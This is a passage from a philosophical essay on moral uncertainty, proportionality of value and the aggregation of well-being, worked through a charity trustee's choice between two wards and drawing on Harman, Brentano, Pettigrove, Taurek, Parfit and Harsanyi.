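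Another approach is to equalise the stakes across theories. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. When there are only two options, this removes any difference in stakes, so the trustee would again follow the likelier view. A later proposal avoids this result by equalising the spread of each theory's values over all *possible* options, but it requires deciding how to count infinitely many of them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that there may be a single scale of choiceworthiness on which every theory's options can be placed, although it isn't obvious that rival theories share one. In *Does mite make right?* (2016), Hedden considers the search for a theory of such decisions "doomed to failure".

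The trustee can do the calculation once with relief as the unit and once with life as the unit, and see whether the answer changes, without having to solve the general problem. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the answer is the same either way.

### Do credences about value have any authority?

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think the trustee shouldn't do these sums. On their view, what she should do depends on what is really valuable, not on how likely she thinks something is to be valuable.

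Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost certain that eating meat is permissible, and Weatherson asks us to suppose that she is right. Carla would be reckless to use the bottle, even if it turned out to be syrup, because she would be risking other people's lives. Weatherson denies that Martha would be reckless to order the steak. She knows what happened to the cow, and her only risk is that her moral opinion is false. To order the tofu as a precaution, she would have to be moved by a concern for morality as such, which Weatherson, following Smith, regards as a fetish.

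Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, has a different argument, about blame:

1. People are to blame for what they do only if they shouldn't have done it, given their state of mind.
2. Suppose moral credences determine what people should do, given their state of mind. Then someone who is certain that a terrible act is morally required should do it.
3. So that person would not be to blame for doing it.
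4. But people who do terrible things out of sincere conviction often are to blame.
5. So moral credences don't determine what people should do.

For step 4, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake. Max knows he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

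Harman also imagines a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he has 10% credence that this is true. Suppose keeping the promise is better by 1 on his usual view and worse by 10 on the speaker's. Teaching her then has an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 1, so under the rule he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he refused.

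Harman accepts that doubt about the facts can affect what a person should do. Jill should still give drug A, because her doubt concerns what the drugs will do. But if relief from pain really is worth slightly more than an extra year of life, then on this view the trustee should fund good A, whatever credence she gives to the alternative, because her own estimate of value would have no authority.

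### Following a truth one cannot see

The trustee can't act on this advice without judging what the true values are, just as the bank couldn't carry out her standing order until somebody named a ward. Telling the trustee to "follow what is really valuable" is no more useful than telling Jill to "give him the drug that will cure him." Andrew Sepielli writes, in a passage Harman quotes, that we can guide ourselves only by our representations of the world.

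Hedden argues that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty because anyone who thinks hard enough can in principle work out moral truths, whereas some facts can't be worked out that way. But anyone can in principle work out the thousandth digit of pi too, and if you have to decide before you can do so, you should still pay at most ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if you guess the digit correctly.

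Weatherson's better answer is that every theory eventually holds people to a standard they might not accept. The trustee could be unsure whether to follow the likelier view, which favours A, or to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which favours B. She could look for a further rule to decide, and then doubt that rule too. At some point, anyone assessing her choice has to use a standard that doesn't depend on her opinion of it. Weatherson concludes that it may as well be a standard about what is actually valuable.

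This shows that no rule can accommodate every possible doubt, but some rules are still easier to use than others. The trustee can multiply her credences by her figures even if she isn't sure that she ought to, but she can't simply set her credences to match the truth. MacAskill and colleagues add that people run out of doubts fairly quickly, since few of us can understand what it would mean to be uncertain at the fourth level.

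They also give an example that is hard for Weatherson and Harman to explain. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for years about the value of chimpanzees and will set out her reasons. It seems obvious that Susan should buy the letter before she uses the vial. But if a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing, it is best to give Anne the whole vial, and if it counts as much as a human's, it is best to give Charlotte the whole vial. In both cases, it is best to keep the $5. So someone who should do what is in fact best should never buy the letter. The only good reason to buy it is that Susan doesn't know what is best.

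The argument about blame is harder to answer. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, but they think Susan is excused because she did her best to work out what was right. Harman replies that someone like Max could have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him, and still be to blame. Most of us would probably agree with her about Max. One could accept this and still reject step 1 by saying that people can do what makes sense given everything they believe and still deserve blame for caring so little about their victims.

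Harman accepts that, in one sense, the father shouldn't teach his daughter *if* he is to be guided by his moral credences, but she finds this sense uninteresting. She compares this to asking what someone should believe about the age of the earth if she considers only what her friend Tom says and ignores the scientists. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that this sense is interesting because it describes a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do. The comparison with Tom seems unfair, since the woman who listens only to Tom is ignoring evidence she has, while the trustee is trying to use all of hers.

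The father's case may show only that he gave the speaker too much credence. If a speech without a good argument shouldn't have moved his credence to 10%, he can't use the 10% as an excuse, any more than the trustee can excuse herself with an unread report. Harman considers this repair but rejects it because, if testimony can justify moral beliefs, Max's upbringing could have justified his beliefs, and Harman would still blame him.

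The charge of fetishism has little force against the trustee, who cares directly about pain relief and longer lives. Weatherson himself accepts that it can be reasonable to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or take unfair advantage of others, since these concern particular values rather than rightness as such. The risk of giving too little weight to people's lives seems to be a reason of the same kind.

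Weatherson writes in *Normative Externalism* (2019, quoted in Field's 2020 review) that people should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own". The trustee can agree and still do the sum, because she can use her own credences without favouring them for being hers.

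## Preferring the greater good, and by how much

If the trustee calculates that one project is worth one and a half times as much as the other, she could want it one and a half times as much, spend one and a half times as much on it, or choose it and ignore how much more it is worth. These policies can have very different results.

### What "better" means

Franz Brentano gave one of the earliest versions of the fitting-attitude account in an 1889 lecture, which appeared in English as *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. He held that a thing is good if it is right to love it, with "love" covering every favourable feeling from mild liking to joy. But he thought it absurd to say that one thing is better than another if it is right to love it more intensely. If something is really good, he said, nobody can be wrong to rejoice in it with all their heart. On the intensity view, people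 would have to survey all the other goods in the world before celebrating anything, in case they used up too much of their limited strength. Those who believe in an infinitely good God could give everything else only an infinitely small share of their finite love, which in practice means none.

Brentano concluded that the better of two things is the one it is right to *prefer*. Olson explains in *Brentano's Metaethics* that Brentano thought of preference as an emotion that compares two things, not as a tendency to choose one. Loving one thing more than another, in this sense, doesn't mean loving it more intensely. A man can be as happy as he has ever been about a football result and still prefer, without hesitation, that his brother's operation succeed.

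In his 1903 review, G. E. Moore praised the book highly but thought Brentano had misunderstood "better". If "good" means "worthy of love", then "better" should mean "*more worthy* of love", but Brentano had started from "worthy of *more love*". The answer to one sum may be 12 and the answer to another 5, but a pupil who gets both right is no more right about the 12. Similarly, it may be right to love a symphony a great deal and a nursery rhyme a little, without either love being more right than the other. If being good is just being rightly loved, this difference in the amount of love doesn't make the symphony better. Moore concluded that rightness itself must come in degrees.

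He didn't think switching to preference solved the problem. Suppose the trustee has one bed and two patients in equal need, and she gives the bed to the first. Her choice is right, but choosing the second would have been right too. So a preference can be right without its object being better.

We can answer this second objection by saying that one thing is better than another if people *ought* to prefer it, so that the opposite preference would be a mistake. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, points out that a fitting-attitude account can use both requirements and permissions. The trustee may prefer either patient but isn't required to prefer either one, so neither claim to the bed is better. It also matters who does the preferring. C. D. Broad suggested in 1930 that a good thing might be one that is a fitting object of desire for any mind with an adequate idea of the thing's non-ethical features.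 A trustee who has the patient numbers wrong doesn't have an adequate idea of the two projects, so her preference isn't evidence about which is better.

Moore's first objection is harder to answer. Andersson and Green Werkmäster (2020), in *How Valuable Is It?*, defend the kind of view he criticised, on which a thing's degree of value is how intense an attitude it is fitting to have towards it. On the rival view, which they trace to Moore, its degree of value depends on how fitting the attitude is. Many philosophers say that an attitude is fitting when there is a conclusive reason for it, and a reason can't be more or less conclusive, just as Usain Bolt wins two races equally if he comes first in both, even if he runs faster in one. Individual reasons vary in strength, but if any one of them were enough to make a thing good, global warming would be good because it helps vineyards in northern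 Europe. A follower of Moore would have to use the overall balance of reasons instead.

Even then, measuring value by the strength of reasons seems to rank some things wrongly. If the reasons for admiring one nurse slightly are overwhelming, while the reasons for admiring another enormously are only just sufficient, the first nurse would count as more admirable. Andersson and Green Werkmäster suggest that strong reasons instead make a thing's value *resilient*, meaning that the balance of reasons could shift a long way before the thing stopped being valuable.

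They say that Moore's point about the meaning of words doesn't affect them, because they are explaining what value is, not what "better" means. They find it harder to dismiss his thought that something of greater value must have a stronger claim on us. They answer Brentano's worry about infinite goods by saying that an infinitely good thing might call only for the most intense love possible, or for more love than one currently has. This may be enough for the love of God, but it doesn't settle how much love a believer should have left for anything else.

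### Loving in proportion

Brentano's definition only ranks goods. The proportionality principle, on which attitudes and actions should match the degree of value in their objects, goes further and says how far apart our responses should be. Pettigrove (2022), in *What Virtue Adds to Value*, quotes two versions. Robert Nozick wrote that "something is askew" when the intensity of a response is out of proportion to the size of the value. Thomas Hurka's version is more exact. Suppose that one thing, *x*, has *n* times the intrinsic value of another, *y*. Someone who loves both for their own sakes should then love *x* exactly *n* times as much, and any other ratio makes the combination of the two loves an evil in itself. In symbols, the best division of love is one where

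love of *x* ÷ love of *y* = value of *x* ÷ value of *y*.

If relief for 60 patients is worth 60 and relief for 40 is worth 40, the trustee should love the first 1.5 times as intensely as the second. Intensities of 15 and 10 would do, as would 30 and 20. If they were 15 and 14, each love would still be good in itself, but the combination would be flawed because she would care too little about the difference.

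This principle covers everything people care about, including goods they can do nothing to bring about, whereas Broome's rule about expected goodness concerned what a person would choose.

Hurka's formula partly escapes Brentano's complaint because it fixes only the ratio. Someone may rejoice in a small good as much as they like, provided they would rejoice even more in a greater one. But people can't increase their love without limit, so the most they can feel for the greatest good limits how much they may feel for all the others. And if one good were infinitely greater than another, the formula would leave no love for the lesser good, just as Brentano feared.

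The formula also needs numbers that may not exist. Brentano doubted that anyone could find out that one pleasure was twice as great as another. He thought it would be ridiculous to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times, equals the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. The trustee can say that relief for 60 is 1.5 times as good as relief for 40 only because she is counting patients in equal pain and assuming that the benefits add up, which most comparisons don't allow.

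A person whose feelings are slightly out of proportion has not necessarily acted wrongly. Hurka (1997) points out in *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue* that people often can't control their attitudes. Even when they can, falling short is wrong only if morality requires them to produce the most good possible, and it might require them only to produce enough. He also considers a gentler version of the principle, on which a mildly disproportionate division of love is still good and only a seriously disproportionate one is bad, though he finds it arbitrary where one draws the line. The gentler version seems a sensible concession, since nobody could notice whether they loved one thing 1.5 or 1.6 times as much as another.

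### Spending in proportion

A person who loves two causes in the ratio of 3 to 1 would usually be mistaken to divide her money between them in the same ratio. Suppose a unit of money does 3 units of good in the first cause and 1 unit in the second, and she has 100 units to give. If she gives everything to the first cause, she does 300 units of good. If she gives 75 to the first and 25 to the second, she does 225 + 25 = 250. The proportional split does 50 fewer units of good because each of the 25 units of money given to the second cause would have done 2 more units of good in the first.

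She can still care about the second cause when she gives it nothing, though the decision may make her feel uncaring. She can be glad when someone else supports it and sorry when it fails, and she would give to it herself if the first cause closed.

Dividing the money can be right when returns diminish. Suppose the first 60 units of money given to the first cause still do 3 units of good each, but any more do only half a unit each because the charity has run out of easy-to-reach patients. The second cause still does 1 unit of good per unit of money.

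| Given to first and second cause | Good done if returns are constant | Good done if returns diminish after 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 75 and 25 | 250 | 212.5 |
| 60 and 40 | 220 | 220 |

With diminishing returns, the best split is 60 to 40. She finds it by giving each unit of money to the cause where it will do the most good. The proportional split, 75 to 25, does better than giving everything to the first cause, but only because it happens to send some money to the second. It would be the best split if the good done by the next unit given to a cause halved whenever the total already given to that cause doubled, but there is no general reason to expect this.

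The trustee's own choice is simpler, since her money will fund one ward or the other, and paying for only sixty per cent of a ward might not relieve anyone.

### Love, ambition and forgiveness

Pettigrove argues that the proportionality principle, even as a rule for feelings, conflicts with some of the attitudes we most admire. Parents love their children before they know anything about them. Good parents don't love a ten-year-old more than a four-year-old for reasoning better and having more developed tastes, or a patient teenager more than his sarcastic twin sister. A mother who took the principle seriously might send her daughter off to school with a warning that if she doesn't do her best, "Mummy will be obliged to love you less".

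Pettigrove rejects the reply that parents respond to what a child might become. He argues that they would then have to love a baby with a fatal illness less than a healthy one, and love most children less as they grew up, since every year rules out some of the things a child could have become. If every human being had infinite value instead, the principle could no longer explain why we should treat honest people better than liars, as its supporters want it to. A defender could say that all people have the same finite worth, whatever their talents. This would explain why parents shouldn't rank their own children, but not why they love them more than the children next door.

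Ambition raises a similar difficulty. Pettigrove imagines a scholar, Joan, who falls in love with the legend of King Arthur as a student and spends thirty years on medieval Welsh literature. She could arguably have done worthier things. At her retirement, her colleagues and students praise her dedication without first checking whether Welsh literature deserved it. She also couldn't have used the principle to choose a career when she was young, because people often can't appreciate what is good about a profession until they have spent years in it. A defender could say that Joan did more good in a field she loved than she would have done in a worthier one that bored her. This is sometimes true, but many people could have been happy and successful in several careers, and we don't expect them to have picked the most valuable one.

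Forgiveness seems to fit the principle worst, since there is nothing to forgive unless someone has behaved badly. An apology may justify less anger, but Pettigrove thinks it rarely earns back everything the offender has lost. If a friend betrays you and says sorry, a strictly proportionate response might be to move from hostility to indifference, but most people would expect more from forgiveness.

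Pettigrove doesn't want to abandon proportion completely. Something has gone wrong if a woman loves a cup of coffee as much as her child, or if a student devotes his life to making the world's largest ball of twine. He suggests a threshold that an object must reach before it merits a certain attitude, and perhaps a ceiling above which it calls for a stronger one. Between the two, people may respond as they like. He adds that we should sometimes explain a good response by the character of the person responding. A generous person forgives because she is generous, much as the sun in the Gospel of Matthew rises on the evil and the good.

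Two of the published replies agree with Pettigrove about proportion and disagree about what should replace it. Pinsent, in *Commentary*, thinks the basic mistake is assuming that all goods lie on a single scale. A good apple, a good car and a good person have little in common, and many value theorists already reject the single scale, so he suspects that Pettigrove is arguing a settled point. He also criticises Pettigrove for moving attention from the thing valued to the person valuing it, as if a wrongdoer's repentance contributed nothing to forgiveness. Burgess (2022), in *Virtues and Values, Without Disproportion or Dysfunction*, sees talk of proportion as useful but rough common sense, like the idea that a punishment should fit the crime. He doubts that the goodness of a virtue is always fundamental, as Pettigrove claims, because we also judge virtues by what they do. For example, some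 communities have used an ideal of honour to justify killing women, which is a good reason to reform the ideal.

However, it is hard to tell good forgiveness from bad without some form of the principle. Someone who forgave a torturer as quickly as they would forgive a friend for being late to lunch would seem not to understand what the torturer had done. Pettigrove's threshold can exclude the ball of twine, but it gives no guidance on two forgivable wrongs when one is far worse.

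The example of parental love is convincing about how we should love people, but it doesn't show that we may want goods for them out of proportion to what the goods are worth. Suppose a mother loves her two children equally, and one has a broken leg and the other a splinter. She will want the leg treated first, and we would think less of her if she didn't. If she wanted the splinter treated first because that child was more charming, her love would have distorted her judgement.

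Joan's career is a better counterexample, because she did choose between goods. But she was choosing how to spend her own life. Few people would accept the same explanation from a trustee who gave a charity's money to Welsh literature because it fascinated her.

### When neither good is greater

Both Brentano's definition and the proportionality principle assume that we can say which of two goods is greater. Brentano admitted that we often can't. He thought knowledge and noble love were each good in themselves, but that nobody could say whether a particular act of insight was better than a particular act of love. He did reject the claim that one act of noble love outweighs all of science. He argued that each act is a finite good, so enough acts of insight must add up to more than any finite amount. This shows that neither kind of good always outweighs the other, but not how much of one it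 takes to outweigh the other. Brentano said that when we can't detect which is better, the difference might as well not exist for practical purposes.

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that such goods need not be equal. Good A is again a year's relief from pain for ten patients, and good B is an extra year of life for ten others.

1. After careful thought, the trustee finds that neither A nor B is better.
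2. A+ would relieve eleven patients instead of ten, so it is better than A.
3. But A+ doesn't seem better than B either. One more patient is not enough to settle such a difficult comparison.
4. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equal, although neither is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this relation parity. Goods on a par are still comparable, since B is clearly better than a year's relief for one patient and clearly worse than a year's relief for a thousand.

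Someone could resist the argument at step 1 or step 3. Perhaps one of the goods is better and the trustee can't tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague here, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair, so "A is better" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Broome has defended this kind of explanation. Andersson and Green Werkmäster also prefer to do without incommensurable values, and suggest that in vague cases we may only be able to place a thing's value within a range.

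The trustee needs to know which explanation is right, because they give her different amounts of freedom. If one good is better and she doesn't know which, she should use her credences to calculate which has the higher expected value. If the two goods are on a par, neither is better, so she has no unknown ranking to estimate.

For Rabinowicz, two goods are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Suppose that a reasonable person could value an extra year of life at anything from 0.8 to 1.5 times as much as a year's relief. Good B is then worth between 8 and 15 years' relief. If A relieves ten patients, some reasonable people will prefer A and others B, and improving A slightly so that it relieves eleven doesn't change this. But everyone should prefer B if A would relieve only seven patients, and A if it would relieve sixteen.

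So parity gives the trustee freedom, but only within the range. She may care more about pain or more about length of life, and she doesn't have to believe that a colleague with the opposite preference is mistaken. As Moore points out, two different choices can both be right.

She also has to use this freedom consistently. Suppose she gives up A+ for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday. Each trade is permissible, but together they leave her with relief for ten patients instead of eleven, which nobody could reasonably prefer. She can avoid this by settling on one rate of exchange between pain and life, or at least by remembering what she has already turned down.

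She might also declare two projects on a par whenever her mother would benefit from the lesser one. She should fix the range before she learns who the patients are. If she would still call the projects on a par with her mother in the other group, she isn't inventing the parity to suit herself. Even then, she should leave the choice to her colleagues or toss a coin.

None of this gives her a reason to favour the nearby ward. Both wards offer the same kind of relief to patients in equal pain, so she doesn't have to weigh different kinds of good against each other. Brentano would have considered this an easy case. One of his few rules for recognising the better of two goods is that a good is better than one that exactly matches only part of it. Relief for the 40 nearby patients is just like relief for any 40 of the 60 distant ones, and the distant project relieves another 20.

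### Is it better to help more people?

John Taurek denied this in 1977. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. If he knew none of them, he would toss a coin, to give each person an equal chance of survival. If the one were a friend, he thought he could give it to his friend.

Taurek argued in part that the one person could reasonably use the drug to save himself if it were his own. That person would not have to agree that it would be better for the five to live, because it would not be better for *him*. And if he may choose his own life over theirs, Taurek saw no reason why somebody else should be obliged to choose differently for him. Taurek also denied that the losses add up, because no one stands to lose more than one life. Korsgaard raises a similar doubt about aggregation.

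Derek Parfit replied the following year that a permission to favour oneself need not extend to other people. Perhaps you may save your own arm instead of a stranger's life, because giving up an arm is a lot to ask. But if I could save either your arm or the stranger's life, I should save the life. So even if the one person may keep the drug for himself, it doesn't follow that a bystander may give it to him, or that the deaths of the five would be no worse than his. Parfit also denied that a total matters only if someone experiences it. If we give the same weight to saving each person, saving five counts for more than saving one.

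Taurek could say that he *does* give everyone the same weight, by giving them all the same chance. This is a coherent idea of equality, but if a coin toss decided between the wards, ten fewer patients would get relief on average, and Taurek has to deny that this makes the outcome worse.

There is another route to the usual answer that doesn't require her to add one person's relief to another's. Frances Kamm has defended an argument of this kind. Applied to the wards, it goes as follows:

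1. Relieving 40 patients in the distant ward would be exactly as good as relieving 40 in the nearby one, since all the patients are in equal pain.
2. Relieving those 40 distant patients *and 20 more* would be better than relieving just the 40. It is better for the 20 and worse for nobody.
3. Anything better than one of two equal goods is better than the other.
4. So relieving 60 distant patients is better than relieving 40 nearby ones.

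Even someone who thinks that everything good is good for somebody can accept step 2. Taurek's best response is probably to reject step 1. If the two groups of 40 are not exactly equal but related like goods on a par, adding 20 people to one group might make no difference, just as adding an eleventh patient to good A didn't make it better than B.

But relief and longer life differ in kind, so reasonable people might weigh them differently. The two groups of 40 differ only in who is in them. If that keeps their relief from being equally good, then it matters in itself whose relief it is, which an impartial person can't accept. She may still conclude that people are permitted to save their friends, but not on the grounds that saving the larger number would have been no better.

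Taurek therefore leaves much more room for personal preference than Parfit does. He would let the owner of a drug save one friend instead of five strangers, and presumably instead of fifty. On Parfit's view, people may have some freedom to protect themselves even when the outcome is worse, and as he and Crisp argued against Sidgwick, they may also have special reasons to help those close to them. But the trustee is spending money that belongs to a charity for all hundred patients, not giving up her own arm or drug. If she sends the money to the nearby ward because her mother is there, strangers who have no say in the matter bear the loss.

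## Writing down an impartial scale of value

The two wards are easy to compare because all the patients are in equal pain. Next year the charity may have to choose between patients with quite different conditions. The trustee would like to leave her successors a written scale that gives every outcome a number and doesn't depend on whose mother is in which ward. Economists have a standard way to build such a scale for one person, but putting several people on the same scale is harder.

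### What a utility function records

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain how to use gambles to set these numbers. Suppose Ann has an itchy rash, and we assign 0 to no treatment and 1 to a complete cure. If an ointment that partly relieves the rash is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 70% chance of a complete cure and a 30% chance of no treatment, its utility is 0.7.

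On this scale, the utility of a gamble is always its expected utility. Suppose a weaker cream is worth 0.3, and a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of the two Ann gets. If we replace each treatment with the gamble that matches it, her chance of a cure is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the coin toss is worth 0.5.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points is arbitrary, like the choice of 0 or 32 for the freezing point of water. But the ratios of differences stay the same whatever numbers we choose, so the step from nothing to the ointment is always 7/3 times as big as the step from the ointment to a cure.

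The numbers represent whatever ranking we start with. If we start with Ann's preferences, the numbers represent what she would choose, which may not be what is good for her. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use "utility" both for a number that represents preferences and for a person's good, and that philosophers have copied them. A trustee who counts her mother as 22 patients also has a consistent utility function, but for an impartial scale she has to start from a ranking of what is *better*, either for a particular person or overall.

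### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that an overall scale must be a sum of individual ones. His theorem was about preferences, but Broome restates it in terms of betterness. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall also obeys expected utility theory.
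3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.
4. So we can choose a utility scale for each person such that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher.

To see where the adding comes from, suppose Ann's fellow patient Ben has migraines. On his own scale, no treatment is 0, a cure is 1, and a certain pill is worth 0.6. On the overall scale, let 0 mean that neither patient gets treatment and 1 that both are cured. How good is it overall if Ann gets the ointment and Ben gets the pill? Call the answer *x*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof, applied to this case, goes as follows:

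- Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads means that both patients get their treatment and tails that neither does. In the other, heads means that only Ann gets hers and tails that only Ben gets his. Each patient has a 50% chance of treatment either way, so by premise 3 the two tosses are equally good overall.
- Giving Ann the ointment and Ben nothing is as good as a 70% chance of curing Ann alone, because it is equally good for Ann and makes no difference to Ben. If curing Ann alone is worth *a* on the overall scale, the ointment alone is worth 0.7*a*.
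- In the same way, if curing Ben alone is worth *b*, the pill alone is worth 0.6*b*.
- So 0.5*x* = 0.5 × 0.7*a* + 0.5 × 0.6*b*, and therefore *x* = 0.7*a* + 0.6*b*.

This result is notable because the claim that benefits to different people add up follows from the rules of probability and was not assumed. Anyone who agrees with Taurek that five deaths are no worse than one must reject a premise or deny that equal losses to different people are equally bad.

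But the proof doesn't determine *a* and *b*. We know only that they sum to 1, since curing both patients is worth 1. If they are equal, *x* is 0.65. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, *x* is 0.62. To choose between these figures, somebody has to judge how curing a rash compares with curing migraines. Broome once argued that the theorem presupposes such comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey claimed that it lets us derive them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that it does neither. The example supports them, because the weights come from the ranking of what is better overall, which the trustee must already have.

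The premises are also open to doubt. Expected utility theory requires that, of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. If relief from pain and a longer life can be on a par, this is false, and the trustee can't have a single scale that covers both. Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967. Suppose there is one bed and two patients in equal need. If it is equally good for either to get the bed, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them, but many people think the toss is fairer. One could reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome, but then it is harder to say what each patient's outcome consists of.

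The two coin tosses in the proof raise a doubt about Premise 3. One toss always leaves the patients equal, since either both get treatment or neither does, while the other always leaves them unequal. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself may prefer the first toss, even though neither patient has any reason to care which one the doctor uses.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument, which he first published in 1953, imagines a person who doesn't know who they are going to be:

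1. One prospect is at least as good as another overall exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
2. A rational observer's preferences obey expected utility theory.
3. When the observer imagines taking a particular person's place, with that person's tastes and other traits, the observer ranks prospects by how good they are for that person.
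4. So one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities, on suitable scales, is higher.

The equal chance makes the observer impartial, and serves much the same purpose as Sidgwick's point of view of the universe. Not everyone thinks such an observer would maximise a sum. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose whatever was best for the worst-off person. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Rawls had to abandon standard decision theory to reach this answer.

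Even if Harsanyi is right about the sum, the observer still has to compare Ann with Ben. The observer treats giving Ann the ointment and Ben the pill as a 50% chance of being Ann with the ointment and a 50% chance of being Ben with the pill. Premise 3 determines how the observer ranks treatments as Ann and how the observer ranks them as Ben, but not whether it is worse to be Ann with a rash or Ben with a migraine.

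### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Harsanyi thought he had proved utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities without showing that they measure well-being. John Weymark later formalized the objection.

Suppose well-being has units of its own and a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving two people 5 units each produces the same total well-being as giving one of them 10 and the other 0. But total utility is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 in the equal case and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 in the unequal one. Adding up utilities therefore favours the equal split, as prioritarians want, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

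The same square roots determine how much risk is acceptable for one person. A guaranteed 5 units has a utility of 2.24, while a coin toss for 10 units or nothing has an expected utility of 1.58. Broome calls this link between inequality and risk "remarkable and surprising", because inequality raises questions of fairness and risk to a single person does not. But if the premises are true, anyone who thinks it is bad to gamble with one patient's well-being must also think it is bad to distribute well-being unequally among several, and to the same degree.

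Harsanyi needed utility to increase linearly with well-being, so that neither risk nor inequality would be bad in itself. On its face, this is implausible. If the value of someone's day depends on how many hours they spend thinking about philosophy, this assumption implies that one hour for certain is no better than a coin toss for two hours or none. Broome thinks economists came to believe it largely because they used "utility" to mean both well-being and the numbers that describe a person's choices. Kenneth Arrow had warned them in 1951 that one could square all the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original numbers are convenient for describing choices, but that doesn't give them special standing in ethics.

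When Sen pressed the point, Harsanyi accused him of a "cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen would still be adding up utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) note that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a precise measure. Suppose some movers are comparing cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. It would be helpful for one of the movers to choose a meaning, and odd to object that he hasn't proved it is the real one. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi likewise chose a meaning for "twice as great a gain in well-being".

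Broome offers a more positive reason to measure well-being by utility. Suppose that, on some provisional scale, getting 5 for certain is better for someone than a coin toss for 10 or 0. One explanation is that the loss from 5 to 0 is larger than the gain from 5 to 10. We can say this if the size of a benefit is how much it counts when we weigh it against others. Harsanyi's theorem makes this more plausible, because the same utilities measure how much benefits count against each other both within one life and between lives. Prioritarians can still disagree, but they need another way to measure well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agreed that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but rejected their proposal.

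Greaves seems right that ordinary talk of well-being is too imprecise to settle this, but the trustee may not need to settle it. She can ask whether, for a single patient, a guaranteed moderate improvement would be better than a coin toss between a large improvement and none. If she accepts Harsanyi's premises, her answer also determines how much she should favour spreading benefits evenly among patients.

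### Ann's unit and Ben's unit

Suppose the charity can afford either treatment X, which would cure Ann's rash, or treatment Y, the pill that would take Ben 60% of the way from untreated migraines to a cure. Ann gains 1 on her scale and Ben gains 0.6 on his. If the trustee only compares these numbers, the trustee will choose X.

But a unit on Ann's scale is the difference between having and not having a rash, while a unit on Ben's is the difference between having and not having migraines. If the trustee judges that Ben's unit is worth two of Ann's, Y is worth more than X, by 1.2 of Ann's units to 1. They would be worth the same if Ben's unit were worth about 1.67 of Ann's.

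Both scales are impartial, because each ranks the treatments in the same order whoever receives them. Suppose the patients changed places, so that Ann had the migraines and Ben had the rash. If the trustee treats the units as equal, curing Ben's rash still scores 1 and giving Ann the pill still scores 0.6, so the money should go to treating the rash. If she counts a migraine unit double, the scores are still 1 and 1.2, so it should go to the pill.

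A trustee who treats the units as equal is still estimating their value, so the choice isn't neutral. It assumes that getting rid of a rash does as much good as getting rid of migraines, which is probably a bad estimate.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. It follows that everyone's utilities can go on a single scale, which rules out giving Ben extra weight because he is Ben. But to apply the principle, the trustee has to know whether two people are equally well off, for example whether Ann with her rash is as well off as Ben with a mild headache. Greaves accepts that without a common unit, Harsanyi's theorems support only a weighted sum of well-being, in which different people may have different weights.

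### Ways of fixing the units

The same problem arises when people compare units between moral theories, and some proposed solutions are the same. One is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation. This assumes that everyone has equally much at stake, and the results depend on which options are on the list. If someone added an operation that would do Ben twice as much good as curing his migraines, his best option would be twice as far from his worst, and the pill would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, although it would help him as much as before.

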